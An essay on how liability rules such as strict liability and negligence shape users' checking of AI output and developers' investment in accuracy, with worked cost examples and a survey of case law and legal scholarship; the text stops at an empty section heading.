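# Liability rules and the checking of AI outputs that users cannot verify

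## The economics of accidents, applied to AI output

Liability rules determine who pays when one person's conduct harms another. They matter for AI because people now rely on its output in work that affects others. Doctors read scans with a model's help, insurers use models to screen claims, and consultants send clients reports that a model drafted. Some of this output is wrong, and the person relying on it often cannot tell, or could find out only by spending at least as much time as the AI saved. The loss often falls on someone who had no say in using the system.

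The developer is the company that builds the AI system and sells access to it. The user is the person or firm that relies on the output in their work. The third party is someone else harmed by an error, such as a patient or a client. The law can leave the loss with the third party, move it to the user or the developer, or divide it. Each choice affects how carefully users check, how much developers spend on accuracy, how often people use the AI, and whether they keep using it. Economists long ago developed a model of such choices for accidents involving cars, barges and restaurants.

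### The least total cost

In a 1970 book, Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, treated it as axiomatic that accident law exists mainly to minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the cost of avoiding them. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, recalls that until Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase began publishing on the subject in the early 1960s, the only economic question people asked about accidents was how best to compensate the victims. The newer question was how the law changes behaviour before an accident.

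Some accidents are therefore not worth preventing. A firm that spends $500 to prevent $200 of harm wastes $300, even if the victim wanted the harm prevented. Calabresi advised assigning responsibility to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the least expense. This works best when one party can prevent the accident alone. That is seldom true of AI errors, because a developer can remove some of them and a user can catch some of the rest.

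The criterion also does not depend on who ends up poorer. If a user pays a third party $10,000 in damages, the payment transfers money without adding to society's total loss. Posner faults Calabresi for counting an uncompensated victim as a cost in itself. An argument that victims deserve payment as a matter of justice has to come from outside the model.

The best-known test of how much prevention is enough comes from the American judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted her mooring lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody noticed the leak. She sank with her cargo of flour. Hand had to decide whether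 the barge's owner was at fault for the attendant's absence. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of the barge breaking away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits those precautions is negligent if B is less than P times L.

The Hand formula multiplies the probability of a harm (P) by its size to get the expected harm, then compares that with the cost of a precaution. Taken literally, it goes wrong when a precaution removes only part of the risk. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* therefore takes P to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability. In this marginal form, the rule is to keep adding precautions as long as the next one costs less than the expected harm it averts. Hand's own judgment already leaned that way. An attendant on board would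 have prevented the sinking but not the collision, so Hand made the owner bear a share of the sinking damage and none of the collision damage.

In the marginal form of the test, the value of one party's precaution depends on what the other party has done, which matters a good deal for AI. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, give an example. With no precautions, there is a 10% chance of a $1,000 loss, so expected harm is $100. The injurer can eliminate the risk for $60, and the victim can halve it for $40. Either precaution passes the test on its own. But once the victim has spent $40, only $50 of expected harm remains, and the injurer's $60 precaution is no longer worth taking. A court that took the victim's conduct as given would excuse the injurer. The total cost would then be $90, made up of the victim's $40 and the remaining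 $50 of expected harm, although the injurer could have eliminated the risk for $60. Feldman and Kim believe that Hand applied the test this way, taking the other party's actual conduct as given. In the usual economic model, each party's precaution is instead judged on the assumption that the other behaved efficiently.

### Two rules, and the care they produce

Under strict liability, the liable party pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care, which is the level of care the law requires. "Care" here means anything that makes a single use of a dangerous thing less likely to cause harm.

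Strict liability and negligence can both lead an injurer to take the right amount of care. The economist John Prather Brown showed this in 1973, and Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) gives a short proof. Let x be what the injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The best level of care for society, x*, minimizes x + p(x)h. A strictly liable injurer pays for both the care and the harm, so its expected total is also x + p(x)h and it chooses x* on its own. Under negligence, suppose the court sets due care at x*. An injurer who spends x* pays nothing more, so it has no reason to spend above that level. An injurer who spends less is liable and expects to pay x + p(x)h, which is at least x* + p(x*)h and therefore more than x*. Both rules make x* the injurer's cheapest choice for the same reason. A party takes the right care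 when taking less would leave it to bear the harm that the care would have prevented.

Under strict liability, a judge needs to determine only how much harm occurred and who caused it. Under negligence, the judge must also determine the best level of care and how much care the defendant took. That may be feasible for a mooring line, but for an AI system it requires knowing the error rate, the share of errors that a competent check would have found, and what the check would have cost.

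Courts ordinarily apply negligence and generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as the use of explosives. Shavell (2018) argues against this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Under the courts' approach, judges would see a weaker case for strict liability as AI drafting became more common, even though the total harm grows with use.

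### How much of the activity

Care is the precaution someone takes each time they do something, and the activity level is how often they do it. Even perfectly careful drivers can hit more pedestrians by driving more miles. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, found that the two rules differ in their effect on the activity level.

Under negligence, a driver who takes due care owes injured pedestrians nothing. Such a driver weighs the benefit of a trip only against its private cost, and so takes some trips that aren't worth the expected loss they impose on strangers. A strictly liable driver expects to pay for that loss, and so takes only the trips that are worth more than their full cost. Let x* be the cost of due care per trip, p(x*) the probability of an accident when the driver takes due care, and h the harm an accident causes. At the optimum, the benefit of the last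 trip equals x* + p(x*)h. A strictly liable driver stops there, but under negligence the driver continues until the last trip is worth only x*. The difference, p(x*)h, is the residual loss, meaning the expected harm that remains when everyone takes due care. Drivers take too many trips under negligence because they ignore this loss.

The result also holds when the injurer is a business. Shavell's example is a taxi trade in which competition drives fares down to cost. Under negligence, careful drivers pay no damages, so fares leave out the harm to pedestrians and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares include the expected harm, and people take fewer rides. An AI developer is in the same position as the taxi drivers when it sells to users whose clients suffer the errors. If the developer never pays for the residual loss, the price of the AI will not include it.

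Weil points out that courts could in principle ask whether a car trip was worth taking, but in practice do not, because the trip's value to the person making it is too subjective for a judge to assess. Courts also do not assess what Weil calls the mode of an activity, such as the choice of a heavy car over a bicycle. A firm makes a similar choice when it uses a cheap, error-prone model for a job that a better model would do more safely. Courts can compensate, crudely, by demanding more care. Shavell shows that when a negligence rule cannot control the level of an activity, the best standard of due care will usually be above x*, because the extra precautions avert some harm and also discourage some of the activity by making it less rewarding. A court might therefore sensibly demand more checking of AI output than the harm averted by the checks alone would justify, since it has no other way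 to limit how many unread drafts a firm sends out.

Strict liability does better in this comparison only when victims are passive. If pedestrians also choose how much to walk, each side would have to bear the whole loss to choose correctly, but they cannot both bear all of the same loss. Shavell proved that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done gets both activity levels right. The assumption of a passive victim seems fair for most AI errors. Shavell gives the example of a surgeon who performs the wrong procedure on an anaesthetised patient, and a patient whose doctor wrongly trusts a model can do about as little to prevent the harm. But AI errors involve two parties on the injuring side, the user and the developer, and this creates a similar problem because they cannot both pay the victim the whole of the same damages.

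### Checking and accuracy

The user's care is mostly checking whether an output is wrong before acting on it, while the developer's is investment in accuracy. In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) apply the accident model to developers and what they call "operators", starting with why the law should step in. It would not need to if everyone affected could bargain freely with full information, because they would agree among themselves on who should prevent what. Developers and users do have contracts, but they know different things about the system, and the victims are often not party to any of the contracts.

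In Shavell's 1980 model, customers who know exactly how risky each seller's product is will push sellers towards the right level of safety under any liability rule, or with no liability at all. If customers lack that knowledge, the choice of rule affects the outcome. For example, diners who underestimate the risk of food poisoning eat out too often if they bear the residual loss themselves, but the right amount if the restaurant compensates them. Users who overestimate an AI system's accuracy resemble those diners, but they can also misjudge how much to check its output.

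### Three meanings of "cannot verify"

People who complain that nobody can verify AI output may mean that checking costs more than it saves, that no check would find the error, or that a court cannot tell afterwards whether anyone checked. Liability affects each problem differently.

**Checking costs more than it saves.** Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that inspection is worthwhile only if its ability to tell good from bad, on a scale from zero to one, multiplied by what is at stake, is at least as great as its cost. Cao applies this inequality to telling human work from machine work, but it has the form of the marginal Hand formula and holds equally for finding errors. Academic peer review is a current example. Cao cites a field report by Esau and colleagues on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning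 conference, which found at least 50 with fabricated citations. Three to five expert reviewers had reviewed each of those papers, and any of them could have looked up the references. Sarel noted in *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023) that confirming whether a source exists takes effort and perhaps some expertise. At the volume of a large conference, that effort adds up to more than reviewers will give.

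A reviewer who skips the references saves an evening, and the readers bear the consequences. The check may therefore not be worthwhile for the reviewer even when it is worthwhile for society. In those cases, a rule that puts the loss on the person who could have checked will change whether the check is done. If the check isn't worthwhile for society either, nobody should want it done. Cao contrasts peer review with legal practice, where courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that an AI invented, and concludes that lawyers now check because the penalties for not checking outweigh the effort. Cao's evidence is the sanctions and court orders, not a count of how many lawyers check, so the conclusion is plausible but unmeasured. Technology also affects which checks are worthwhile, since software that looks up references automatically would make this one nearly effortless.

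**No check would find the error.** Here the ability term in Cao's inequality is zero, and no amount of money or threatened damages will raise it. AI detectors, which universities use to judge whether a student's essay came from a machine, come close to this case. Goldbach (2026), the founder of a plagiarism-software business, explains the change in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*. A plagiarism report pointed to a matching passage with a publication date, which anyone could look up, while a detector gives a number with no source to compare. The Straits Times' *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* (2026) describes a dispute at Adelphi University in New York, where the detector Turnitin scored a student's essay as "100 per cent" AI-generated. The student denied it, and two other detectors rated the essay entirely human. The extra scores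 could not settle the dispute, because nothing in the essay itself showed which score was right. In January 2026 a New York court annulled the finding.

Errors that nobody can find in a single case may still be measurable across many cases. Goldbach cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the writing in 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The testers could measure this because they knew who had written the essays. A developer can therefore know its error rate, and pay for it, even when no user could spot an individual error. A user can also sometimes make a check possible by changing the process. Goldbach wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work, which would give an examiner evidence besides the detector's score.

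**A court cannot tell afterwards whether the user checked.** Economists call a fact "verifiable" when a judge can establish it, but "provable in court" avoids confusion with verifying outputs. Health insurance is a current example. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reviews work by the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, who finds that proprietary AI, not a human reviewer, often generates insurers' refusals to pay for care, while trade secrecy claims shield the algorithms from scrutiny. A patient with a refusal letter cannot tell whether a reviewer studied the file for an hour or approved the algorithm's answer in seconds. Outsiders can obtain the insurer's records, but slowly. Plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth over its nH Predict algorithm in November 2023, and nearly three years later *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter,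 2026) reports that the suit has forced the company to turn over internal information. Even a complete record may show only that someone opened the file, not how carefully they reviewed it.

Whether courts can observe care affects the choice of liability rule. Shavell's 2005 survey uses the example of how often a driver glances in the rear-view mirror. Courts cannot observe this, so they cannot make it part of due care, and a negligence rule gives the driver no reason to glance often enough. Strict liability does, because the driver pays for the collision even if the court knows nothing about the glances. Much of the checking of AI output is also care that courts cannot observe.

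### The standard example

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to draft reports, and 2% of the drafts contain an error that costs a third party $10,000. If nobody takes precautions, the expected harm is $200 a draft. The firm, as user, can check a draft at a cost of k dollars. A check catches 80% of errors, which lowers the share of drafts that cause harm to 0.4% and the expected harm to $40 a draft. The developer can halve the error rate to 1% at a cost of $30 a draft. If both act, the check catches 80% of the remaining errors, and 0.2% of drafts still cause harm.

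| Course | Errors that get through | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Checking only | 0.4% | $40 | k | k + $40 |
| Accuracy only | 1% | $100 | $30 | $130 |
| Both | 0.2% | $20 | k + $30 | k + $50 |

Checking alone is best when the cost of a check, k, is below $90, and improving accuracy alone is best when k is above $90. Checking alone brings the total to k + $40, while accuracy alone brings it to $130, down from $200 if neither is done. Doing both always costs $10 more than checking alone, because once a check catches four errors in five, halving the error rate costs $30 and saves only another $20. If a check costs $50, the firm should check, for a total of $90. If it costs $120, checking would bring the total to $160, so it is better for the developer to spend its $30 and the firm to send the drafts out unchecked.

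The interaction that Feldman and Kim describe appears in these numbers too. A check is worth $160 on the original system but only $80 on the improved one. Suppose k is $120 and the firm is already checking. The developer's improvement would cost $30 and save only $20, so it doesn't seem worth making on its own. The two parties can therefore end up with a total cost of $160 a draft, when improving the system and not checking would bring it down to $130. The opposite problem arises over a narrower range of checking costs. If k is $85 and the developer has already improved the system, a check costs $5 more than it saves, so the total stays at $130, although checking alone would have brought it to $125. More generally, the better the AI, the less a check is worth. At an error rate of 0.1%, a check saves $8 a draft, which is too little to pay most people to read a report properly.

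The figures also determine how many drafts the firm should produce. With k at $50, the lowest possible cost per draft is $90 ($50 for the check and $40 in residual loss), so a draft is worth producing only if it is worth at least $90 to the firm after paying for the AI. The example assumes that everyone knows the error rate, that correcting an error once found costs nothing, that the third party cannot protect itself, and that everyone is risk-neutral. Some of these assumptions will fail in real cases, most often the first.

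"Cannot verify" can mean three things, each with a different effect on the example. If it means that checking costs more than it saves, this happens when k is above $160 on the original system, or above $80 on the improved one. If it means that no check would find the error, the catch rate falls from 80% to zero, so a check adds k to the total without preventing any harm, and the lowest possible total is $130, achieved by improving accuracy alone. If it means that checking cannot be proved in court, every number in the table stays the same, but a judge cannot distinguish a firm that spent k on a draft from one that spent nothing.

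## Strict liability for the user

Under strict liability, the firm in the standard example pays for every error that reaches a third party, however carefully it checked. A checked draft then costs the firm k + $40 and an unchecked one costs $200, so the firm checks when k is below $160, or below $80 if the developer has improved the system. Checking is worthwhile for society below the same thresholds, because the firm now bears every cost of the draft.

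The liability rule also affects how many drafts the firm produces. Suppose the firm could produce 1,000 drafts a year, and their value to the firm, before checking costs and damages, is spread evenly from $0 to $400. A firm that owes no damages produces all 1,000 and checks none. The drafts are worth $200 each on average and do $200 of expected harm each, so the net gain to society is zero. A liable firm that can check a draft for $50 produces only the 775 drafts worth more than $90, for a net gain to society of about $120,000.

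If no check would find the error, the firm can change only how much it uses the system. It drops the drafts worth less than $200, and the remaining 500 bring a net gain of $50,000. Liability can therefore reduce harm even when a firm cannot prevent a system's errors, because it makes the firm drop the jobs that aren't worth the harm. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents operate through a new kind of company, argues that holding the human behind an agent liable deters nothing when preventing the harm was impracticable. That is true of the care a firm takes, but liability still affects which jobs it gives the system.

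### When a liable user checks

In the standard example, an error in a draft harms someone unless the firm catches it. Professionals also use AI for advice on whether to take a risk, and they can protect the client by declining it. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model this kind of user in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. For example, a doctor chooses between surgery and an established drug, or a lawyer between a trial and a settlement. The safe option has a payoff of zero. The risky option brings the user V, but with probability q the case is bad, and then the client suffers harm H and the user a further loss d. This loss includes damage to the user's reputation and any concern the user has for the client's wellbeing.

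Before choosing, the user can buy a signal from an AI system. With probability ρ, the system's accuracy, the signal is reliable and correctly identifies the case as good or bad. Otherwise the system hallucinates, and its signal is random, with an even chance of being right. Overall, the signal is correct with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The user can then pay k for a check, which exposes a hallucination with probability m and never flags a reliable signal. A user who finds a hallucination discards the signal and knows no more about the case than before buying it.

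De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2, in arbitrary units. A liable user who takes the risk without advice has an expected payoff of 4 − 0.3 × (20 + 4) = −3.2, so the user chooses the safe option. An unfavourable signal does not change that choice, so the user has a decision to make only when the signal is favourable.

A favourable signal comes either from a reliable reading of a good case, with probability 0.7ρ, or from a hallucination, which is a coin toss, with probability (1 − ρ)/2. Hallucinations therefore make up (1 − ρ)/(1 + 0.4ρ) of all favourable signals. Detecting a hallucination saves the user 3.2, the expected loss from taking the risk without information. A check detects four in five hallucinations, so it is worth 2.56 times the probability that the signal is a hallucination. At a cost of 0.2, the check is worthwhile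 if that probability is above 7.8%, which happens when accuracy ρ is below about 0.89.

The user can also ignore the AI and play safe, which brings zero. Averaged over all cases and before subtracting the price of the system, a user can expect 4.4ρ − 1.6 from following favourable signals unchecked and 3.08ρ − 0.42 from checking them first.

| Accuracy ρ | Follow unchecked | Check first | Best course for a liable user |
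|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.16 | −0.11 | Ignore the AI |
| 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.35 | Check |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.12 | Check |
| 0.75 | 1.70 | 1.89 | Check |
| 0.95 | 2.58 | 2.51 | Trust it unchecked |

The user ignores the system when its accuracy is below about 0.14, checks favourable signals between 0.14 and 0.89, and trusts them without checking above 0.89. A user who could not check would ignore the system below 0.36, so between 0.14 and 0.36 the user relies on the system only because they can check it.

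In general, let A stand for q(H + d) − V, the expected loss from taking the risk blind. The user starts checking at an accuracy of

((1 − m)A + k) / ((1 − m)A + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k))

and stops at

(mA − k) / (mA − k + 2(1 − q)k).

A cheaper or more reliable check widens this range at both ends. If the cost of checking, k, rises above about 1.42 and the other parameters stay the same, nobody checks at any level of accuracy.

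De Chiara and colleagues conclude in Remark 1 that a liable user makes the socially efficient choices about both checking and risk. The user receives V and bears H, d and k, so the user's best choice is also best for society. Shavell uses the same reasoning in his proof for strictly liable injurers.

This assumes that all of d is a loss to society. Some of it may instead be a transfer, because patients who leave one surgeon go to another. If all of d were a transfer, checks would be socially worthwhile only at accuracies between about 0.10 and 0.83, and a liable user who kept checking up to 0.89 would be slightly too careful. The error would be much larger with no liability. With these parameters, a user who owed no damages would take the risk without consulting the AI, because the gain of 4 would make up for the loss of reputation even if that loss were certain.

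### Why the developer does not improve the system

So far the system's accuracy has been fixed. In the full model, the developer can raise it above a publicly known baseline, ρ0, but users cannot see whether the developer has done so. De Chiara and colleagues consider this realistic because developers often keep details of their training data and architecture secret.

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the developer invests nothing in accuracy under user liability (Remark 3). The most the user will pay depends on the accuracy they expect. The developer can charge this price whether or not it improves the system, and improving it costs money. The user foresees this and pays only for the baseline. A higher price cannot signal a better system, because a developer that had skipped the improvement could charge the same. Price does signal quality in some markets, but De Chiara and colleagues note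 that this generally requires the better product to cost more per unit to make. In their model, the developer instead pays for accuracy once, before any sale.

The same thing happens in the standard example if a check costs $120. With the original system, the liable firm minimizes its costs by checking, for a total of $160 a draft. With the improved system, it could send drafts out unchecked and expect to pay $100 in damages, so it would pay up to $60 more per draft for the improvement, which costs the developer $30. But the firm cannot tell whether the developer has improved the system, so the developer could charge the extra $60, leave the system unchanged and keep the full amount. The firm therefore refuses to pay extra, and the developer never makes the improvement.

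| Cost of a check | What the liable firm does | Total per draft | Lowest attainable total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Checks | $90 | $90 | $0 |
| $120 | Checks | $160 | $130 | $30 |
| $200 | Sends drafts out unread | $200 | $130 | $70 |
| No check works | Sends drafts out unread | $200 | $130 | $70 |

The firm bears k + $40 or $200 a draft, whichever is lower. When k is below $90, this is the best attainable result. Above $90, the firm's cost exceeds the best attainable by an amount that grows with k, up to $70 a draft. User liability therefore works well when output is cheap to check and badly when users cannot verify it. The firm also produces too little. If no check works, it produces only the 500 drafts worth more than $200, for a net gain of $50,000. At a total cost of $130 a draft, it would produce 675, for a net gain of about $91,000.

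The problem disappears if users can observe accuracy. At k = $120, the firm pays extra for the improvement and the developer makes it. At k = $50, the firm would pay only $20 extra because its checks already catch most errors, so the developer is right not to spend $30 on the improvement. The firm will pay more than $30 extra exactly when k is above $90, which is also when improving the system is best for society.

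De Chiara and colleagues prove a general result (Remark 5) that if accuracy is public, user liability leads to the best investment by the developer and the best choices by the user. The developer in their model is a monopolist that can charge the user the full value of the system, which already accounts for the harm because the user pays for it. They note that Hay and Spier reached a similar result in 2005 for competitive product markets, provided that users can afford the damages. With De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative parameters and cost function, a developer starting from an accuracy of 0.5 would raise it to about 0.64 if users could see the change, and the net value of each use would rise from 1.12 to 1.33. If users cannot see the change, accuracy stays at 0.5.

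Remark 3 is probably too pessimistic about real markets, because the model has only one sale. A firm that sends out 1,000 unread drafts a year can expect about 20 claims if the error rate is 2% and about 10 if it is 1%. It can therefore roughly estimate the system's accuracy from the damages it pays, and it can change supplier. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) finds no evidence that product liability has increased investment in safety, but says that reputation and safety legislation play a role. If AI is similar, developers will make some effort even without liability. Reputation will have less effect where errors take years to surface, or where nobody traces the harm back to the AI.

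### How users could learn the accuracy

A firm could measure a system's accuracy before relying on it, but this is expensive when errors are rare. Suppose the firm wants to know whether the error rate is 2% or 1%, and accepts a 5% risk of concluding that it is 1% when it is 2%, and a 20% risk of the opposite mistake. With a check that catches 80% of errors, the firm would have to check about 1,200 drafts. At $120 each, the checks would cost nearly $150,000, and the firm may have to repeat them when the developer updates the model.

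An outside tester can do this once for all users, and more cheaply, by using cases whose right answers are already known. The test of seven AI detectors that Goldbach cites worked this way. Published benchmarks similarly score language models on fixed sets of questions, which helps buyers compare them. But a liable firm needs to know how often a model makes costly mistakes in the firm's own kind of report, and a score on other questions gives only a rough idea of that. De Chiara and colleagues (March 2026) assume that the public knows only the "generic precision of an off-the-shelf model" (the baseline ρ0), and published evaluations fit that description fairly well. They also give developers a reason to improve whatever the tests measure, which may not be what the firm's clients depend on.

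The law could require developers to disclose more. California already makes developers of generative AI post documentation about their training data, according to the digest that accompanies the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), but buyers cannot learn a system's error rate from a description of its training data. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, wants liability law to push developers to inform users about a system's limits, and expects informed users to favour the better systems. Herbosch also notes that developers cannot fully describe systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. This difficulty seems less serious for error rates, because a tester can measure how often a system fails without predicting any particular failure.

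Herbosch generally opposes strict liability for users. He argues that a user's duty of care should grow with the information available, and come close to strict liability only in simple cases where the user is fully informed. De Chiara and colleagues also find that user liability works best when users have good information, but for a different reason. In their model, users who don't know what the developer has done guess correctly that it has done nothing, so they still check the right amount for the system they have. Their lack of information reduces only the developer's investment. Herbosch's objection is stronger if users also misjudge the system's accuracy, as people who overtrust AI do.

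A developer could also promise to pay for errors in its AI's output. In 2023 Microsoft announced that it would protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over material its AI had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit the developer to invest more in avoiding infringement, because it would have to pay for any that occurred. The promise in effect moves part of the liability from the user to the developer. Other developers have instead used disclaimers to admit that their models make mistakes and to urge users to verify the output.

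### The closest existing law

Employers already bear a similar liability, called vicarious liability, for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes this from negligent hiring and negligent supervision, where the employer pays for its own failure to choose or oversee the employee properly. If courts treated an AI agent as an employee, the firm using it would be close to strictly liable. The main difference is that vicarious liability requires the employee to have committed a wrong. A court would have to decide what counts as a wrong by an AI, and the firm would pay nothing for errors outside that definition.

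English law does not treat AI this way. An AI is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does, though an employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out the position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body whose earlier statements courts have often cited, published it in July 2026. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises it.

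Some duties in English law come close to strict liability for users. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the final version of the statement added a passage on "non-delegable" duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely or an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. If an AI causes harm that such a duty covers, the hospital or employer is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use.

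Legal writers disagree about whether vicarious liability could extend to AI agents. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) calls it an awkward fit, because the doctrine depends on the employer's right to control the employee, and an employer may lack that control over a system that acts autonomously and unpredictably. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a firm able to configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably has enough control. The second view seems more persuasive, at least for firms that can switch the agent off. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, courts ask only whether the principal could exercise control, not whether it did. The economic argument also depends less on control over each output than on the firm's power to decide how much to use the agent.

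*Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. The Restatement makes a principal liable for an agent's wrong if the agent acted within its actual authority or the principal ratified the act. The article suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, so the rule would cover developers as well as users. Herbosch regards both discussion of vicarious liability for AI agents and proposals to make them legal persons as misplaced.

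*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gives a policy reason for applying the same standard to AI agents and human employees. Companies could then no longer avoid liability by blaming the AI's "autonomy", which might make them less eager to replace staff. The economic case is that unequal rules distort the choice between employees and AI. Suppose a clerk's draft costs $100 more than an AI's, nobody checks either, and a $10,000 error appears in 0.5% of the clerk's drafts and 2% of the AI's. The clerk's extra $100 plus $50 of expected harm comes to $150, which is less than the AI's $200 of expected harm, so the clerk is the better choice. A firm that is liable for the clerk's errors but not the AI's would ignore the $200 and use the AI.

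Legislatures can also make users liable without treating AI as an employee. California's 2025 act bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This is not strict liability, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to someone else's fault. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the bar applies even to a user with little insight into how the model works, and suggests that companies review the documentation and indemnities their suppliers provide. American anti-discrimination law is stricter. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, an employer is liable if an algorithmic hiring tool has a disparate impact on a protected group, even if a vendor built the tool.

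Bertolini's proposal comes closest to the rule in the standard example. It would make a single operator, defined as whoever controls a high-risk AI system and benefits economically from it, liable regardless of fault. That operator would often be the user, though Bertolini would also accept a version naming both the provider and the deployer. The operator could pass on some of the cost to others in the supply chain. If this included a right to recover damages from the developer, it would give the developer a reason to improve accuracy, which pure user liability does not. Bertolini preferred to turn the European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive into a strict liability rule of this kind, but the Commission had announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive.

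## Negligence: liability only for users who check too little

Under negligence, the firm pays for a harmful draft only if a court finds that the firm checked too little. By the marginal Hand formula, due care on the original system means checking drafts when k is below $160, the expected harm a check averts, and sending them out unread when k is above $160.

### What due care costs the firm

If k is $50, a firm that skips the check expects to pay $200 a draft in damages. It therefore spends the $50 on checking and owes nothing for the errors its checks miss. Third parties still bear the $40 residual loss, so each draft costs society $90. Because the firm ignores that $40, it produces 100 drafts a year that are each worth between $50 and $90, less than they cost society. The waste is modest, at about $2,000 a year.

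If k is $400, due care does not require checking, so the firm pays nothing and third parties bear the whole $200. Only a draft's value to the firm now limits use, so the firm produces all 1,000 drafts and the net gain to society is zero.

| Cost of a check | Due care | Firm pays per draft | Third party bears | Drafts and net gain, negligence | Drafts and net gain, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
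| $50 | Check | $50 | $40 | 875; $118,000 | 775; $120,000 |
| $120 | Check | $120 | $40 | 700; $70,000 | 600; $72,000 |
| $400 | Do not check | $0 | $200 | 1,000; $0 | 500; $50,000 |

Negligence comes within $2,000 of strict liability when output is cheap enough to check, and otherwise has the same effect as no liability.

The firm's bill also drops from nearly $160 a draft just below the $160 threshold to nothing just above it. This rewards firms for using AI whose output is hard to check. With k at $50, the firm would pay up to $50 more per draft for a system that makes the same errors but in a form that no affordable check would catch. Under strict liability, switching to that system would cost the firm $110 a draft.

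Demand for accuracy disappears at the same threshold. Suppose everyone, including the court, can see how accurate the system is. At k = $120, buying the improved system frees the firm from the duty to check, because a check on that system averts only $80 of harm. The firm would pay up to $120 for an improvement that costs $30, so the developer makes it. At k = $400, the firm owes nothing with either system and would pay nothing for the better one, so the total stays at $200 a draft even though the improvement would lower it to $130.

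The court also has to decide which version of the AI system to consider when it judges whether the firm should have checked. At k = $120, a court that assumed the developer had made the worthwhile improvement would excuse the firm from checking. If the developer had not made it, third parties would bear $200 of expected harm and nobody would be liable. As long as only the user faces liability, it seems better to judge the user's checking by the system the user actually had.

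The right standard also changes as systems improve, and by more than the error rate alone implies. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare errors, so verifying highly accurate output can become more expensive. If reviewers caught only half the errors in the improved system, a check on it would be worth $50 instead of $80. A court relying on last year's catch rate would require checks that cost more than they save.

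### Errors that care cannot catch

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that negligence does not work for much of the AI that professionals use. Some systems copy human abilities. For example, a self-driving car's vision system is built to recognise dogs and buses as people do, so a person watching can see when it fails. But "decision-assistance" tools are often built to find patterns that people cannot see, which is why people buy them. A doctor who receives an unexpected diagnosis from such a tool has no principled basis for overruling it. If the diagnosis is wrong, the first evidence of the error may be harm to the patient. If the tool recommends a personalised treatment, the error may never be discovered, because nobody can observe how the patient would have done on another treatment.

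Finding a breach of duty makes sense only if some level of care would have prevented the harm. Selbst therefore concludes that reasonableness must depend on the decision to use the AI. Once a court accepts that decision as reasonable, it cannot fault the user for missing an error that no human could detect. Doing so, Selbst writes, "turns negligence into strict liability". He expects injured people to lose their cases regularly, even if AI reduces the number of injuries.

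Selbst considers two remedies, each of which would let users check some of the errors they now cannot. The first is to build systems whose reasoning people can follow. Researchers working with hospital records found that a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because asthmatics sought help early and received emergency treatment, but a doctor would see at once that it was no reason to withhold care. Ignoring such a mistake could be malpractice. If the model had instead linked pneumonia risk to skin cancer, doctors would not have known whether to believe it. The second remedy is experience. Staff at Duke's hospitals developed a sense of when to trust a sepsis-detection tool, and courts could build such knowledge into the standard of care.

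Another reply is that the harm was foreseeable even if the particular error was not. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues against excusing AI developers merely because the causal path to an injury was novel or obscure. The same point applies to users, since the firm in the standard example knows that about 20 of its 1,000 drafts will contain a costly error, though not which ones. But the only precaution the firm can take with that knowledge is to use the AI less or not at all. So this reply supports Selbst's conclusion that a court should focus on the decision to use the AI.

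His concern is compensation. The problem in the accident model is that if nobody pays for undetectable errors, users employ the AI for jobs that aren't worth the harm, as the last row of the table shows.

### A standard nobody can afford to meet

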